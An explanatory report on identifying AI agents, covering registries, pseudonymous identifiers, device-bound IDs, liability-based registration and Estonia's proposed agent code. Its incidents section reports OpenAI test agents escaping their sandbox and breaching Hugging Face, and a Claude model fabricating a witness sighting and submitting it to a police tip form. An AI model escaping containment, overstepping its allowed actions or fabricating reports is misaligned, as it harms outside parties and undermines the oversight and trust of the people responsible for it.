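# Registries, Identity Disclosure and Watermarks for AI Agents

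## What it means to identify an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as browsing a website, paying a bill or sending a message. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, because agents deal directly with the outside world, such as a flight-booking site. It also notes that agents can work from vague instructions, while conventional programs need exact ones.

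Cloudflare, a web-infrastructure company, reports that more than half of internet traffic no longer comes from humans and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700% (cited in Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). A website, a bank or a court often cannot tell what software sent a request, or for whom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists three uses for this information: checking a counterparty before dealing with it, attributing an action afterwards, and stepping in when an agent malfunctions.

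Governments and researchers have proposed three remedies. A registry is a maintained record that links identifiers to responsible parties. A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to tell a person or a system that an AI is acting, and sometimes on whose behalf. A watermark is a statistical pattern in an output, normally invisible to readers, that a detector can find. Each requires someone to decide first exactly what is being identified.

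### One flight, several answers

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant on her phone to book a flight to Lisbon for under €300, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for €480. She complains, the airline checks its records, and somebody asks which agent made the booking. That question has at least five reasonable answers.

| Level | In the flight booking | What an answer at this level is good for |
|---|---|---|
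| Model | The trained network that chooses each step | Finding a fault common to every product built on it |
| Agent product | The travel assistant: a model plus instructions, tools and surrounding software | Warning other users, or blocking the product |
| Instance | The one running copy that had her task and her history | Reconstructing what happened |
| Provider | The company that supplies or runs the assistant | Complaints, regulation, some lawsuits |
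| Principal | The traveller | Payment, and responsibility for what she asked for |

Naming the underlying model does little to identify an agent, because many agents share the same few models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The product's name is more informative, but the same product can behave quite differently for different customers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore treats each deployment separately, and records its model version, tools, credentials, accountable owner and the period during which that configuration was in force. The configuration matters because an agent with read-only access to a test system poses a different risk from the same product with live banking credentials.

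The instance bought the ticket. Chan, Wei and colleagues compare it to a process in an operating system, where the same program can run many times and each run gets its own number. Identifying the instance may still not be specific enough. If the instance started a helper to compare fares, and the helper pressed "buy", the airline dealt with the helper.

The airline might need only proof that somebody authorised a €480 payment. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that a service can establish that an agent has authority to do something without learning who gave it that authority. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, treat such delegated authority as a kind of identity that lasts only as long as the permission behind it. Naming the principal can also expose private information. Flanagan gives the example of a person who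 wants a flight that suits a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Records that link her agents' activities could reveal all of that, including to companies that had no need to know it.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity ties an action to a human principal. Thick identity picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can impose consequences on it directly. They argue that thin identity will often be insufficient because a principal may be bankrupt, abroad or blameless, and nobody can supervise every decision without losing the benefit of delegating. But a penalty on an agent deters only if it falls on the agent responsible, much as punishing one twin does not deter a sister who does not care about her.

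The case for thick identity depends on the strong assumption that agents will respond fairly predictably to legal penalties. Hadfield and colleagues are more cautious about the legal personhood that would follow. They note that liability, property and company law can already hold someone accountable for an agent's actions, and that separate legal standing might let owners shift their liability onto software. Thin identity is a more modest aim, and the proposals for it are more developed.

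### Why agents are hard to number

Unlike a person or a car, an AI agent has no single body to which an identifier, such as a number plate, can stay attached for years. A provider can run the same configuration thousands of times at once, and Otsuka and colleagues observe that a copied model or key is cryptographically identical to the original. An agent can also split its work among helpers. Arbel and colleagues cite one commercial system, Kimi K2.5, that directs up to 100 of them. Two users' instances can merge into a third that has the memories of both. Providers also replace parts of a long-running agent, first the model, then the instructions, then the stored memory, and there is no obvious moment when the old agent ends and a new one begins. Agents' lifespans also vary widely, and Hadfield and colleagues say an identity scheme has to work for agents that exist "for 20 milliseconds or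 20 years".

This is a problem for any scheme that requires a person to fill in a form before the software acts. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), which deals with agents inside companies, predicts that staff will skip the form or run the agent somewhere the form does not apply. It warns that a control covering only declared agents "governs the compliant subset, which is not the interesting one". The same problem applies to public registries, because the operators with the most to hide have the least reason to enrol.

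Official practice is also unsettled. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. Their proposed project focuses on agents inside an organisation and, for now, excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones that concern websites. One way around the difficulty is to assign identifiers to something that doesn't change, such as the company, person or machine behind the agent.

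### Identifiers, credentials and signatures

NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity warns that many of its terms lack a single, consistent definition. The most important distinction for identifying AI agents is between an identifier and a credential.

An identifier is a unique string that refers to one agent, person, company or machine. An airline that receives a booking request labelled "travel-assistant:4821" can't be sure who sent it, because anyone can type that label. A credential proves the right to use the label, and is usually a secret cryptographic key. The agent's provider creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. It uses the secret key to add a digital signature to each message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature.

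As an example with small numbers, suppose the provider's public key is the pair (33, 3) and its secret key is 7. Software first condenses the booking request into a number, say 4. To sign it, the provider raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The airline raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the request's number, so the airline accepts the request. If a thief had altered the request so that it condensed to 5, the check would still yield 4 and the airline would reject it. Anyone could work out the secret key from a public key this small, but real keys of this type have hundreds of digits, which makes that calculation infeasible in practice.

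The airline still has to know that the public key belongs to the provider. On the web, a trusted third party called a certificate authority vouches for that link. The airline must also guard against a thief who records a valid request and sends it again, so the signed data normally includes the time and a number used only once. Keys sometimes leak and have to be revoked. Revocation means cancelling an identifier, credential or permission so that others stop accepting it, and it protects the airline only if the airline checks for cancellations.

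Even a perfect signature would not resolve the traveller's complaint, because the €480 booking would have passed every check. Otsuka and colleagues stress that a credential shows who is calling but does not guarantee what the caller will do next. An agent with valid keys can misread its task or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

### The proposal to give agents IDs

The proposal to give running agents their own identifiers, rather than only identifying the products they come from, goes back to *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Its starting point is that existing practices do not reliably distinguish one running agent from another. Technical documentation describes a system in general, not the particular copy that sent an email. Access tokens for online services usually identify a user or a device. A request may include the system's name, but any other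 program can include the same name. User accounts separate the activity of different customers, but not of two agents working for the same customer. So a hotel that had trouble with one session of an assistant could not recognise that session if it came back, and an investigator could not easily tell whether the fault lay with the system, the user's instructions or an outsider who had hijacked the conversation.

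Their remedy is an ID made of an identifier and a set of attributes. It is attached to an instance, which they define roughly as one user's continuous session. The simplest identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance, as in "travel-assistant:4821". The attributes can be anything useful to whoever interacts with the instance. They tentatively suggest the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and links to the instances it descends from or has created. Access to some attributes could be restricted. The user's name, for example, might be visible only to government authorities.

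The company running the agent creates the ID when a session starts. Each time the agent produces an output, the company signs the ID and output together, then sends the ID, output and signature to the recipient. If the company signed only the ID, anybody could copy a signed ID from one session and attach it to another agent's output. The signature also has to cover the whole message. If it covered only part of a booking request, an attacker could change the rest, such as the passenger and price, and the signature would still be valid. Because the signature covers everything, any later change breaks it, even the removal of a comma. This is tolerable for a booking request but awkward for an essay that someone means to edit.

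The design is weaker when people run agents on their own computers. A certificate authority would then have to sign outputs at the request of the user's software, and users who control that software can start instances without asking for an ID at all. An ID also doesn't stop abuse by itself. A service can block a badly behaved instance, but its operator can start another with a clean record, so one proposal is to give unfamiliar IDs fewer privileges. Someone with a good ID could lend it out, or pass on what they obtained with it, as adults do when they buy alcohol for minors.

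This design had not been tested, so the recommendation was only for limited experiments in high-stakes settings such as large financial transactions, with agents that lack an ID still able to get service. The follow-up by Chan, Wei and colleagues separated three functions that people tend to conflate under the word "ID". Identity binding links an agent to a legal person. Certification provides claims about the agent that others can verify and an issuer can revoke. The agent ID holds this information. Without identity binding, the airline could use an ID to recognize a returning instance but not to find out whom to sue.

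### Registry, disclosure duty and watermark

The remedies below differ in who must act, who can read the result, and whether they work when the agent's operator does not cooperate.

| Remedy | Who must act | Who can read the result | If the operator does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | The provider or principal enrols, and the agent presents its identifier | Whoever may query the record: the public, counterparties or only authorities | The agent has no entry, which others notice only if they ask for one |
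| Disclosure duty | Whoever the law names, usually the business using the agent or its provider | The person or system on the other side, with no special equipment | The other side learns nothing, though a court can impose a penalty if other evidence turns up |
| Watermark | The company that builds or runs the model | Whoever has the detector, which may need a secret key | The mark survives inaction, but an operator can try to remove it or use an unmarked model |

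According to Chan, Kolt and colleagues, a watermark helps to show whether an AI produced something, while an ID helps to show which AI. A bare disclosure ("you are talking to an AI") also doesn't show which AI it is or whom it acts for. These methods can be combined, since a watermark could carry an identifier and a disclosure could include a registry number.

Staufer and colleagues found little voluntary disclosure or watermarking in their data, which ran to the end of 2025. For 21 of the 30 agents, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI was acting, and only three agents supported watermarks or similar marks in the media they generated. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the products, so some agents may disclose more than their documentation suggests. Six of the 30, however, identified themselves to websites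 with names like those the Chrome browser uses, which makes an agent look like a person.

That habit makes non-cooperation so hard to deal with. A police officer can see that a car has no number plate, but a website that receives an unlabelled request first has to work out whether a human sent it. The puzzles and behavioural tests that sites use for this have become less reliable as software has learned to pass them.

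## A proposed registry of pseudonymous agent identifiers

Twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry met on 8 and 9 August 2026 to discuss the infrastructure needed for a world with many AI agents. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, hosted the meeting with Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Later that month, Hadfield and colleagues published one result of the meeting, a design for agent identifiers that work somewhat like number plates.

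Under this design, an agent registers with a third party, which records its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The agent receives an identifier that means nothing to a stranger but that the registry can trace to a legal person, either a human or a company. Hadfield and colleagues think this could begin without a new law or public body, because standards already exist for delegating limited authority, proving what a user asked for and recording what an agent did.

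Under the proposal, agents would face stricter requirements when the stakes are higher. People show ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and an agent might likewise need ID to open an account, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

### One agent, two shops

The workshop calls the identifier a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, or PPID. "Pairwise" comes from login systems, where each website gets its own code for the same user, so that websites can't match their records by comparing codes. OpenID Connect, a common login standard, describes one way to make such codes. The login service joins the website's name, the user's account number and a secret value, then puts the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that nobody can feasibly reverse. The same inputs always give the same code, so a website can recognise a returning user,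 but a different website name gives a completely different code. The workshop's design doesn't prescribe a formula, but this one would work.

Suppose the registry has given Marta's shopping assistant account number 7731. The assistant orders glucose test strips from a pharmacy and reserves a laptop at an electronics shop. The registry derives the code 4F9C for the pharmacy and B210 for the electronics shop.

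| Who | What they hold | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 4F9C and the order for test strips | A registered agent placed the order, and the same agent has or hasn't been there before |
| Electronics shop | B210 and the reservation | The same, for its own dealings only |
| Both shops, comparing records | Two unrelated codes | Nothing from the codes, though a shared address or card number would give the link away |
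| Registry | Marta's name, account 7731 and both codes | That one person's agent deals with a pharmacy and an electronics shop |
| Court | Whatever it orders the registry to release | For example, that B210 leads to Marta, with nothing about the pharmacy |

Shops often have other ways to match their records, so the codes protect Marta less than they seem to. If two shops deliver to her flat, they can match her address, and the pseudonym hides very little. It helps most when an agent compares prices, reads pages or fills in an enquiry form, because those tasks don't otherwise require her identity.

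Suppose the assistant misreads its instructions and reserves 40 laptops instead of one. Nobody collects them, and the shop, which has turned other buyers away, loses €6,000. The shop has no address or card number for the buyer, only the code B210, so it goes to court, which orders the registry to name the person behind the code. The design allows partial release, so Marta's pharmacy purchases can stay sealed.

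Her name doesn't settle who pays, since she asked for one laptop and the fault may lie with the assistant's provider. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that today's technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. The workshop's partial answer is an "agent profile", a set of facts that the agent files with the registry in advance. Some of its fields would be standard:

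- a bill of materials, which lists the AI models the agent uses, the evaluations they have been through and the agent's provider
- the principal's identity
- the authorisation, meaning what the agent may do and who approved it
- extra fields that depend on the setting, such as a short description of what the agent is trying to achieve.

A shop can ignore the registry, check only that a code exists, or ask for particular fields, which the agent may permit it to see. If the electronics shop had asked for the authorisation and found "one laptop, up to €700", its software could have refused the other 39 reservations. That works only if somebody filled in the field correctly, and the proposal doesn't specify who would check a provider's description of its own agent.

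The profile also weakens the pseudonym. Checking is optional for the shop, but if every large shop requires the principal's identity before dealing with an agent, Marta has little choice about disclosing hers. Hadfield and colleagues want clear rules on who may use ID data and for what purpose, and those rules would have to bind shops as well as the registry.

### What the registry knows

Somebody has to keep the list that connects 4F9C, B210 and Marta. Hadfield and colleagues concede that agent IDs could expose sensitive information about principals, especially if centralised registries store it. Flanagan sees a risk even when the ID identifies only software, because the other information parties exchange to trust an agent may be enough to identify its user.

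The registry could also learn a lot after enrolment. If the pharmacy asks it to confirm 4F9C before every order, the registry's log becomes a record of Marta's shopping. To avoid this, the registry could give the assistant a signed statement that lasts for a day, which the pharmacy can check with the registry's public key without contacting the registry. This would make revocation slower, because an agent could keep trading after the registry cancelled its registration, until its statement expired.

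The workshop proposed placing the sensitive data in escrow with a neutral third party, who would disclose it only through due process of law, after an agent had caused harm. The data would still be stored in one place, and splitting it would protect it better. If the registry held codes and account numbers while the escrow holder held account numbers and names, a thief would have to break into both to link codes to names.

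None of this helps in a country whose courts approve whatever the police request. A registry of personal agents there could give the state a record of people's illnesses, journeys and friendships. Registering only the agents of businesses and public bodies would avoid most of that danger, but it would leave Marta's 40 laptops untraceable. Estonia's narrower scheme starts instead with the people who delegate to software.

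### Who would register

AI Frontiers, which published the proposal, also published a reader's objection that the design assumes agents will present their credentials voluntarily. Another reader pointed out that EU law already treats a business that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system as the provider. Together, these comments raise the possibility that registration would mostly cover companies that a court could find anyway.

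The best reply to the objection that criminals may not register their agents is that agents often need services from businesses that can refuse them. If banks and chip-rental companies turn away unregistered agents, a criminal's agent has to register, do without those services or find a human accomplice. Refusal doesn't work against an intruder who never asks for permission, or on a website that is open to everyone.

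A registry can also burden people, because a website that wants to exclude unregistered agents has to check whether every visitor without an ID is human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that people may end up having to prove they are not AI agents. They prefer strict checks only for consequential actions, which limits this burden because a bank, for example, already asks its customers for identification. A newspaper or public forum usually doesn't, so it would have to add a new check for its readers.

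Even an operator who registers can escape a bad record by starting a new agent, as with IDs for single sessions. The registry could prevent this by deriving the codes from Marta's account instead of the agent's. All her agents would then appear to the electronics shop as B210, so the shop couldn't tell a faulty assistant from its replacement. An operator could still register through a series of shell companies or stolen identities. How well the registry prevents this depends on how carefully it checks principals, which the proposal doesn't specify.

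### One identity per device

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) is a proposal to make extra identities expensive by tying each one to a physical object. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Drake submitted it as an individual, and the organisation has not endorsed it. The October 2026 version expires on 30 April 2027.

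The two highest of its five levels of assurance rely on hardware that stores a secret key and never releases it. The hardware can be the security chip found in most recent PCs or a security token such as a YubiKey, a small device that people plug in to log in to their accounts.

To enrol with a chip, an agent presents the manufacturer's certificate for a key inside the chip. The registrar, the company that handles enrolment, encrypts a random secret with the matching public key, so that only that chip can recover it. The chip then creates a new signing key and returns it with a code computed from the secret. A correct code proves that the signing key comes from inside the chip. The registrar then condenses the certified key into a 64-character fingerprint and looks it up in a central index. If another identity has already used that fingerprint, enrolment fails. For a token, the fingerprint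 comes from the maker's name and the serial number.

An operator who wants 1,000 identities at these levels therefore needs roughly 1,000 devices. At €50 per token, that would cost €50,000, whereas 1,000 software keys cost almost nothing. The link between device and identity is permanent, so an operator who wants to escape a bad reputation has to discard the device as well. Someone who buys a second-hand computer may also be unable to enrol it, because its chip is already linked to another identity. There can be only one index, because with two registries every chip could obtain two identities.

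Honest operators bear this cost too, and the scheme fits badly with how companies run agents, because a server may run thousands of short-lived agents while its chip normally supports only one identity. Agents that run in the cloud or have only a software key can enrol at lower levels, but Drake doesn't claim that identities at those levels are physically scarce, because whoever controls the infrastructure can often create more keys. Marta's assistant presumably runs in its provider's data centre, so it would probably enrol at one of those levels.

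The draft handles privacy in nearly the opposite way to the workshop's design. Each agent gets one permanent public identifier made of 20 consonants, such as id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg, which both the pharmacy and the electronics shop would see. The identifiers have no vowels, so that nobody mass-registers identities hoping to get one that spells a word. Drake accepts that a permanent public identifier makes an agent's activity easy to correlate, and leaves room for applications that prove an agent's level of assurance without showing the identifier. The central record would not contain Marta's name, because the draft bars operators' contact details from it, but a registrar may hold them if it chooses or is required to. A court could therefore learn that the same agent had dealt with both shops without learning whom to summon.

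The draft also gives no registrar, registry or governing body the power to revoke the identity, so that none of them can erase an agent's history or cut it off. The holder can still retire the identity, and a shop can refuse to deal with it. The workshop's registry, by contrast, is meant to let outsiders reach the principal.

Even the highest level has two weaknesses. A dishonest registrar could invent fingerprints for devices that don't exist, and Drake concedes that the index alone couldn't detect this. Malware on the agent's computer could also make the chip produce valid signatures. The working version is in beta, and Drake has tried the newest chip check on only four chips. Drake also runs both the registrar and the two services that the draft lists as relying on it.

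### Limited liability as a reward

Where Drake raises the price of false identities, Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, offers people a reason to register. The model is company law. Entrepreneurs register companies partly because registration protects them: if the company fails, its owners normally lose what they invested and no more. Werbach proposes three tiers for agents:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, so that the legal system can refer to it.
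- Standard registration makes the agent a recognised legal object with defined attributes, and brings legal protections.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is a guarantee that pays claims, and a contract for settling disputes in a form that both people and software can read.

The registry would be stored on a blockchain, and insurers could use its information to insure agents. Werbach expects the resulting insurance market to sustain registration without a government mandate.

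A limit on the owner's liability also limits what a victim can recover. If an agent with a €10,000 bond causes a €50,000 loss and the owner owes nothing beyond the bond, the victim is €40,000 short unless there is insurance. Werbach's backstop is "veil-piercing", the power of a court to make owners pay personally when they have abused a company's separate status. Courts use that power sparingly against companies, so much would depend on whether the bonds were large enough.

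The reward, a cap on liability, also appeals mainly to people who expect to be sued. An operator who plans to stay anonymous has little use for it, because nobody could collect damages from them anyway. Werbach's scheme could do some good by bringing in cautious businesses that would not otherwise register, but it doesn't reach the operators who worry Hadfield and colleagues most.

### Two incidents in July 2026

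Hadfield and colleagues point to an attack on Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets, as a reason to identify agents. The attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit security flaws. They escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) dates the main part of the attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but did not know which model powered it. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study and had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it still could not identify who was responsible.

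OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July, according to Forlini, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. It admitted this publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted, and 13 days after the main part of the attack began.

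A PPID would almost certainly not have shortened this. The agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, and intruders would not present an identifier. Drake's design might have blocked part of the attack, because a copied access token is useless without the device that holds the matching key, but it would have done nothing about the flaws. The culprit was identified through OpenAI's own monitoring and its subsequent decision to come forward, which a malicious operator would not have made.

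The admission did not end the argument about responsibility either. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about their safety.

In the other case, which involved no break-in, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages on 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia had a police form for tips. The model invented a sighting of a suspect and submitted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic's instructions had ruled out logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general.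 The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent. Anthropic disclosed it publicly on 9 October, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

An identifier could have helped here, because nobody was trying to hide the agent. If Anthropic had attached a PPID to everything its test agents sent, and the software behind the police form had checked for one, the tip would have arrived labeled as coming from an agent. If the agent's profile had given its purpose as "trying out tasks on random web pages", the police would have known to ignore the tip. But the police could hardly make identification compulsory, since some witnesses will only come forward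 anonymously, so a false tip from an agent without a label would still look like a human's.

Both companies were testing their agents internally, and probably neither company's agents would have been in the registry. In the workshop's design, an agent registers in order to deal with outsiders. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to do that, so there would have been no obvious reason to register them. OpenAI (2026) says that the test environment gave them no direct internet access and that one of the models was a research prototype never intended for release. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, and Anthropic did use it on live websites. But a customer's registration for an agent built on that model would not cover Anthropic's test, which had different instructions and no customer. Anthropic would have had to register the test agent with itself as the principal.

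A rule could instead apply where traffic leaves an AI developer's network, requiring every outgoing request to carry an identifier for the developer, whether it came from a product, a prototype or a test. That would have labelled the Philadelphia tip, if the form accepted labels. It would have been less reliable against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they used an account on another company's service as a relay, and the relay might not have passed on a label that OpenAI's network attached.

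## Estonia's agent code for people who delegate to software

Estonia's government wants to let people register a second number for software that acts on their behalf. The plan extends a system in which every resident has a public number, and families and companies use those numbers to record who may act for whom.

### Codes, keys and mandates

*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains why that system suits AI agents. The essay gives the personal view of Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, and is not official policy.

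Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, the isikukood. The first digit shows the person's sex and century of birth, and the next six give the date of birth, so the code of a woman born on 14 March 1990 begins 4900314. State registries, banks, pharmacies and school portals file their records under this code. When they exchange data over X-Road, the network that connects their systems, they use the code to match records for the same person. It isn't secret, and it appears on invoices and class lists. Ilves compares it to an address, because knowing it doesn't give anyone access.

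To log in, Estonians need an ID card or one of two phone-based equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID, all of which rely on secret keys and PINs. They log in this way nearly 500 million times a year, about once a day per resident, and make more than 100 million legally binding digital signatures.

The system also stores mandates. A mandate connects two codes and records who grants the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. Parents can see their children's prescriptions this way. A company can let one employee view its bank account and another prepare payments, while only a board member can approve large ones. The permissions can be narrow. Ilves found more than 191 that he could grant for tax and customs reporting alone.

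Suppose Kadri owns a bakery and Liis is its accountant. The bakery gives Liis a mandate to file its tax returns until 31 December. Liis logs in to the tax board's website with her own ID card, so Kadri never has to share her PIN. The website finds the mandate and lets Liis file the return, and the record shows that she filed it for the bakery. She can't open the bakery's customs declarations, and from January she can't file its tax returns either.

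Now suppose Kadri replaces Liis with an agent. Software can already draft a tax return, but it has no identification code, so Kadri can't name it in a mandate. She has to let it use her login instead. The agent can then do anything she can, including opening her health records, and it appears as Kadri on every website it visits.

### A second number for the same person

On 16 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced that he had approved an "AI personal identification code", ERR News reported in *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The Government of Estonia's release, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), said the agents could act for people, companies or organisations. Owners would be able to restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or drawing up a payment, or set a financial limit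 for it.

Bloomberg reported in a headline that Estonia would give bots "legal rights", and a former minister wrote of the first official non-human member of society. Ilves thinks such reactions misread a modest plan. In the design he describes, a person asks for a "linked machine identity", a code in the same format as the personal code but from a separate series. The code is held in a separate register and tied to its owner. In August, the working assumption was that these codes would begin with 9, which no living person's code does, so any system could recognise them from the first digit.

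The new code identifies the person's software in general, so it can serve many agents. Ilves takes this point from Taavi Kotka, an earlier government chief information officer, who notes that one person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a day. Numbering each of them, as China's codes for software agents try to do, means deciding when an updated agent becomes a new one. Estonia could avoid that question, because Kadri could change the model, the product or the provider and keep her code. The code's mandates would look like the one she gave Liis. One might read, "may prepare Kadri's income tax return, may not submit it, until 31 December."

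A single public number gives every service the same code, whereas pairwise pseudonyms give each service a different one. Kadri would lose little privacy when she deals with the state, because state registries already file her records under her personal code. Online shops that don't know her personal code could use the agent code to match their records, so she would lose more privacy there.

### From the June plan to the November bill

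By October the plan was much smaller. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, it would at first let only individuals register, with one agent each. The government would see how that worked before deciding on further steps.

The restriction to individuals excludes the bakery. Liis could perhaps register an agent of her own and let it do the bakery's accounts, but the bakery would then be authorising Liis, who would in turn authorise the agent. The bakery's mandate would have to let her pass on her authority, and the tax board would have to check both authorisations. Businesses had been central to the earlier discussion. In September, *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) had presented registration as a response to an "accountability gap". Its author, Liina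 Vahtras, is the economy and industry minister responsible for the bill.

The one-agent limit also fits poorly with the design Ilves described. If Kadri uses one agent for her email and another for her taxes, she must either register only one of them or let both use the same code. The second option is close to Ilves's idea, but a service then can't tell the two agents apart by their code.

The cabinet approved a bill on 12 November. According to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026), the bill would amend the Public Information Act, which also governs state databases, and let people register a unique agent code. The Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, in *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), gives two aims: to show clearly whether a person or an agent performed an action, and to make agents' actions safe, controllable and traceable to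 a specific person.

After cabinet approval, the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, still has to pass a bill in three readings and the president has to sign it before the code becomes law. Changing the Public Information Act is a natural way to create a register. But other Estonian laws contain the main rules on electronic signatures and on acting as someone's representative, so the change is unlikely to settle when an agent's action binds its owner.

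### Cybernetica's objections

The sharpest criticism came from Cybernetica, a technology company that helped build Estonia's digital state. It sent the government 11 pages of comments on the draft. Daily Baltic reports that the company called the proposal incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, said it could be dangerous if adopted as written, and advised ministries not to approve it.

No ministry approved the bill by the deadline. The only government body that did was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. A missed deadline is weaker evidence of opposition than a refusal, since a ministry may only have wanted changes first. The cabinet, which includes the ministers who run those ministries, approved the bill 17 days after Daily Baltic's report. Деловые ведомости notes that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt.

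Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, both about as secure as an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID.

An agent code that is as public as the personal code needs a secret key to prove who sent a request. Without one, the tax board could look up the code and find Kadri's name, but it couldn't tell whether her agent had sent the request.

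A software agent's key is hard to keep as safe as a person's. An ID card keeps its key inside a chip and requires a PIN that only the owner should know, so a thief needs both the card and the PIN. An agent that files a form at three in the morning has nobody to type a PIN, so whatever unlocks its key must be on Kadri's laptop or the provider's server. Someone who takes over that machine can also use the key, even if a security chip stops them from copying it.

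Ansper also warned that an agent with weaker security and broad authority could lower overall security. Even if Kadri's ID card stayed as safe as ever, a thief who could do the same things with her agent's key would go after the agent. Narrow mandates would limit the damage. If the agent may spend €50 a day for 30 days, a thief can take at most €1,500, but with the key to an unrestricted agent, the thief could empty the account. Limits work only if people set them and if banks and public services enforce them. With 191 permissions for tax and customs alone, many people would probably choose "allow everything".

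Cybernetica has a commercial interest here, because it developed the cryptography behind Smart-ID and could sell something similar for agents. But its argument doesn't depend on that interest, since Estonia already requires a credential from people, whose codes are just as public.

Signing raises a separate problem. An Estonian digital signature has the same legal force as a handwritten one, so an agent with Kadri's signing PIN can bind her to almost anything. The Information System Authority (RIA), the agency that runs much of the country's digital infrastructure, is working on this in a €1 million project. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* (2026) separates three kinds of activity: reading information, taking an action such as submitting an application, and giving approval or a signature. Permission for one shouldn't imply permission for the next. Under such a rule, Kadri's agent could collect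 her figures and fill in the return, then she would read it and sign it with her own PIN. This would be less convenient for her, but her signature would still show that she had approved the return.

RIA's project also lends some support to the complaint that the draft was incomplete. RIA says the government's AI identity plan covers how a person gives an agent authority, while its own project mainly covers how a public service checks that authority. The project runs until April 2028, so if the code came into use much earlier, people could register it before public services had agreed on how to verify it.

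### The minister's reply

According to Daily Baltic, Vahtras replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give AI agents identities of their own.

Under Estonia's plan, an agent owns and owes nothing, despite the headlines about legal rights for bots. Its code can be traced to a person, much as a company's payment card can be traced to the company whichever employee uses it. The government is promising less than it did in June, when it spoke of "digital identities for AI agents" with defined powers.

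The reply is a weaker answer to Ansper. A service can distinguish Kadri from her software only if it is sure that the software using the code is hers, which requires the authentication he asked for. If a stranger uses the code, the register will attribute the stranger's actions to Kadri's agent, and she may have to prove otherwise.

### What a service would learn

How much a service such as the tax board learns depends on what accompanies the code:

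| Question | The agent uses Kadri's login | The agent gives only its code | The agent has a code, its own key and a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is software acting? | The service can't tell | It seems so, but anyone could have typed the code | Very probably |
| For whom? | Kadri, who appears to be acting herself | Kadri, if the code is genuine | Kadri |
| What may it do, and until when? | Everything that Kadri may do | The service can't tell | Whatever the mandate states |
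| Which agent and which model? | The service can't tell | The service can't tell | The service can't tell, unless each agent has a separate key and a record of its model |
| What did Kadri ask it to do? | The service can't tell | The service can't tell | The service can't tell |

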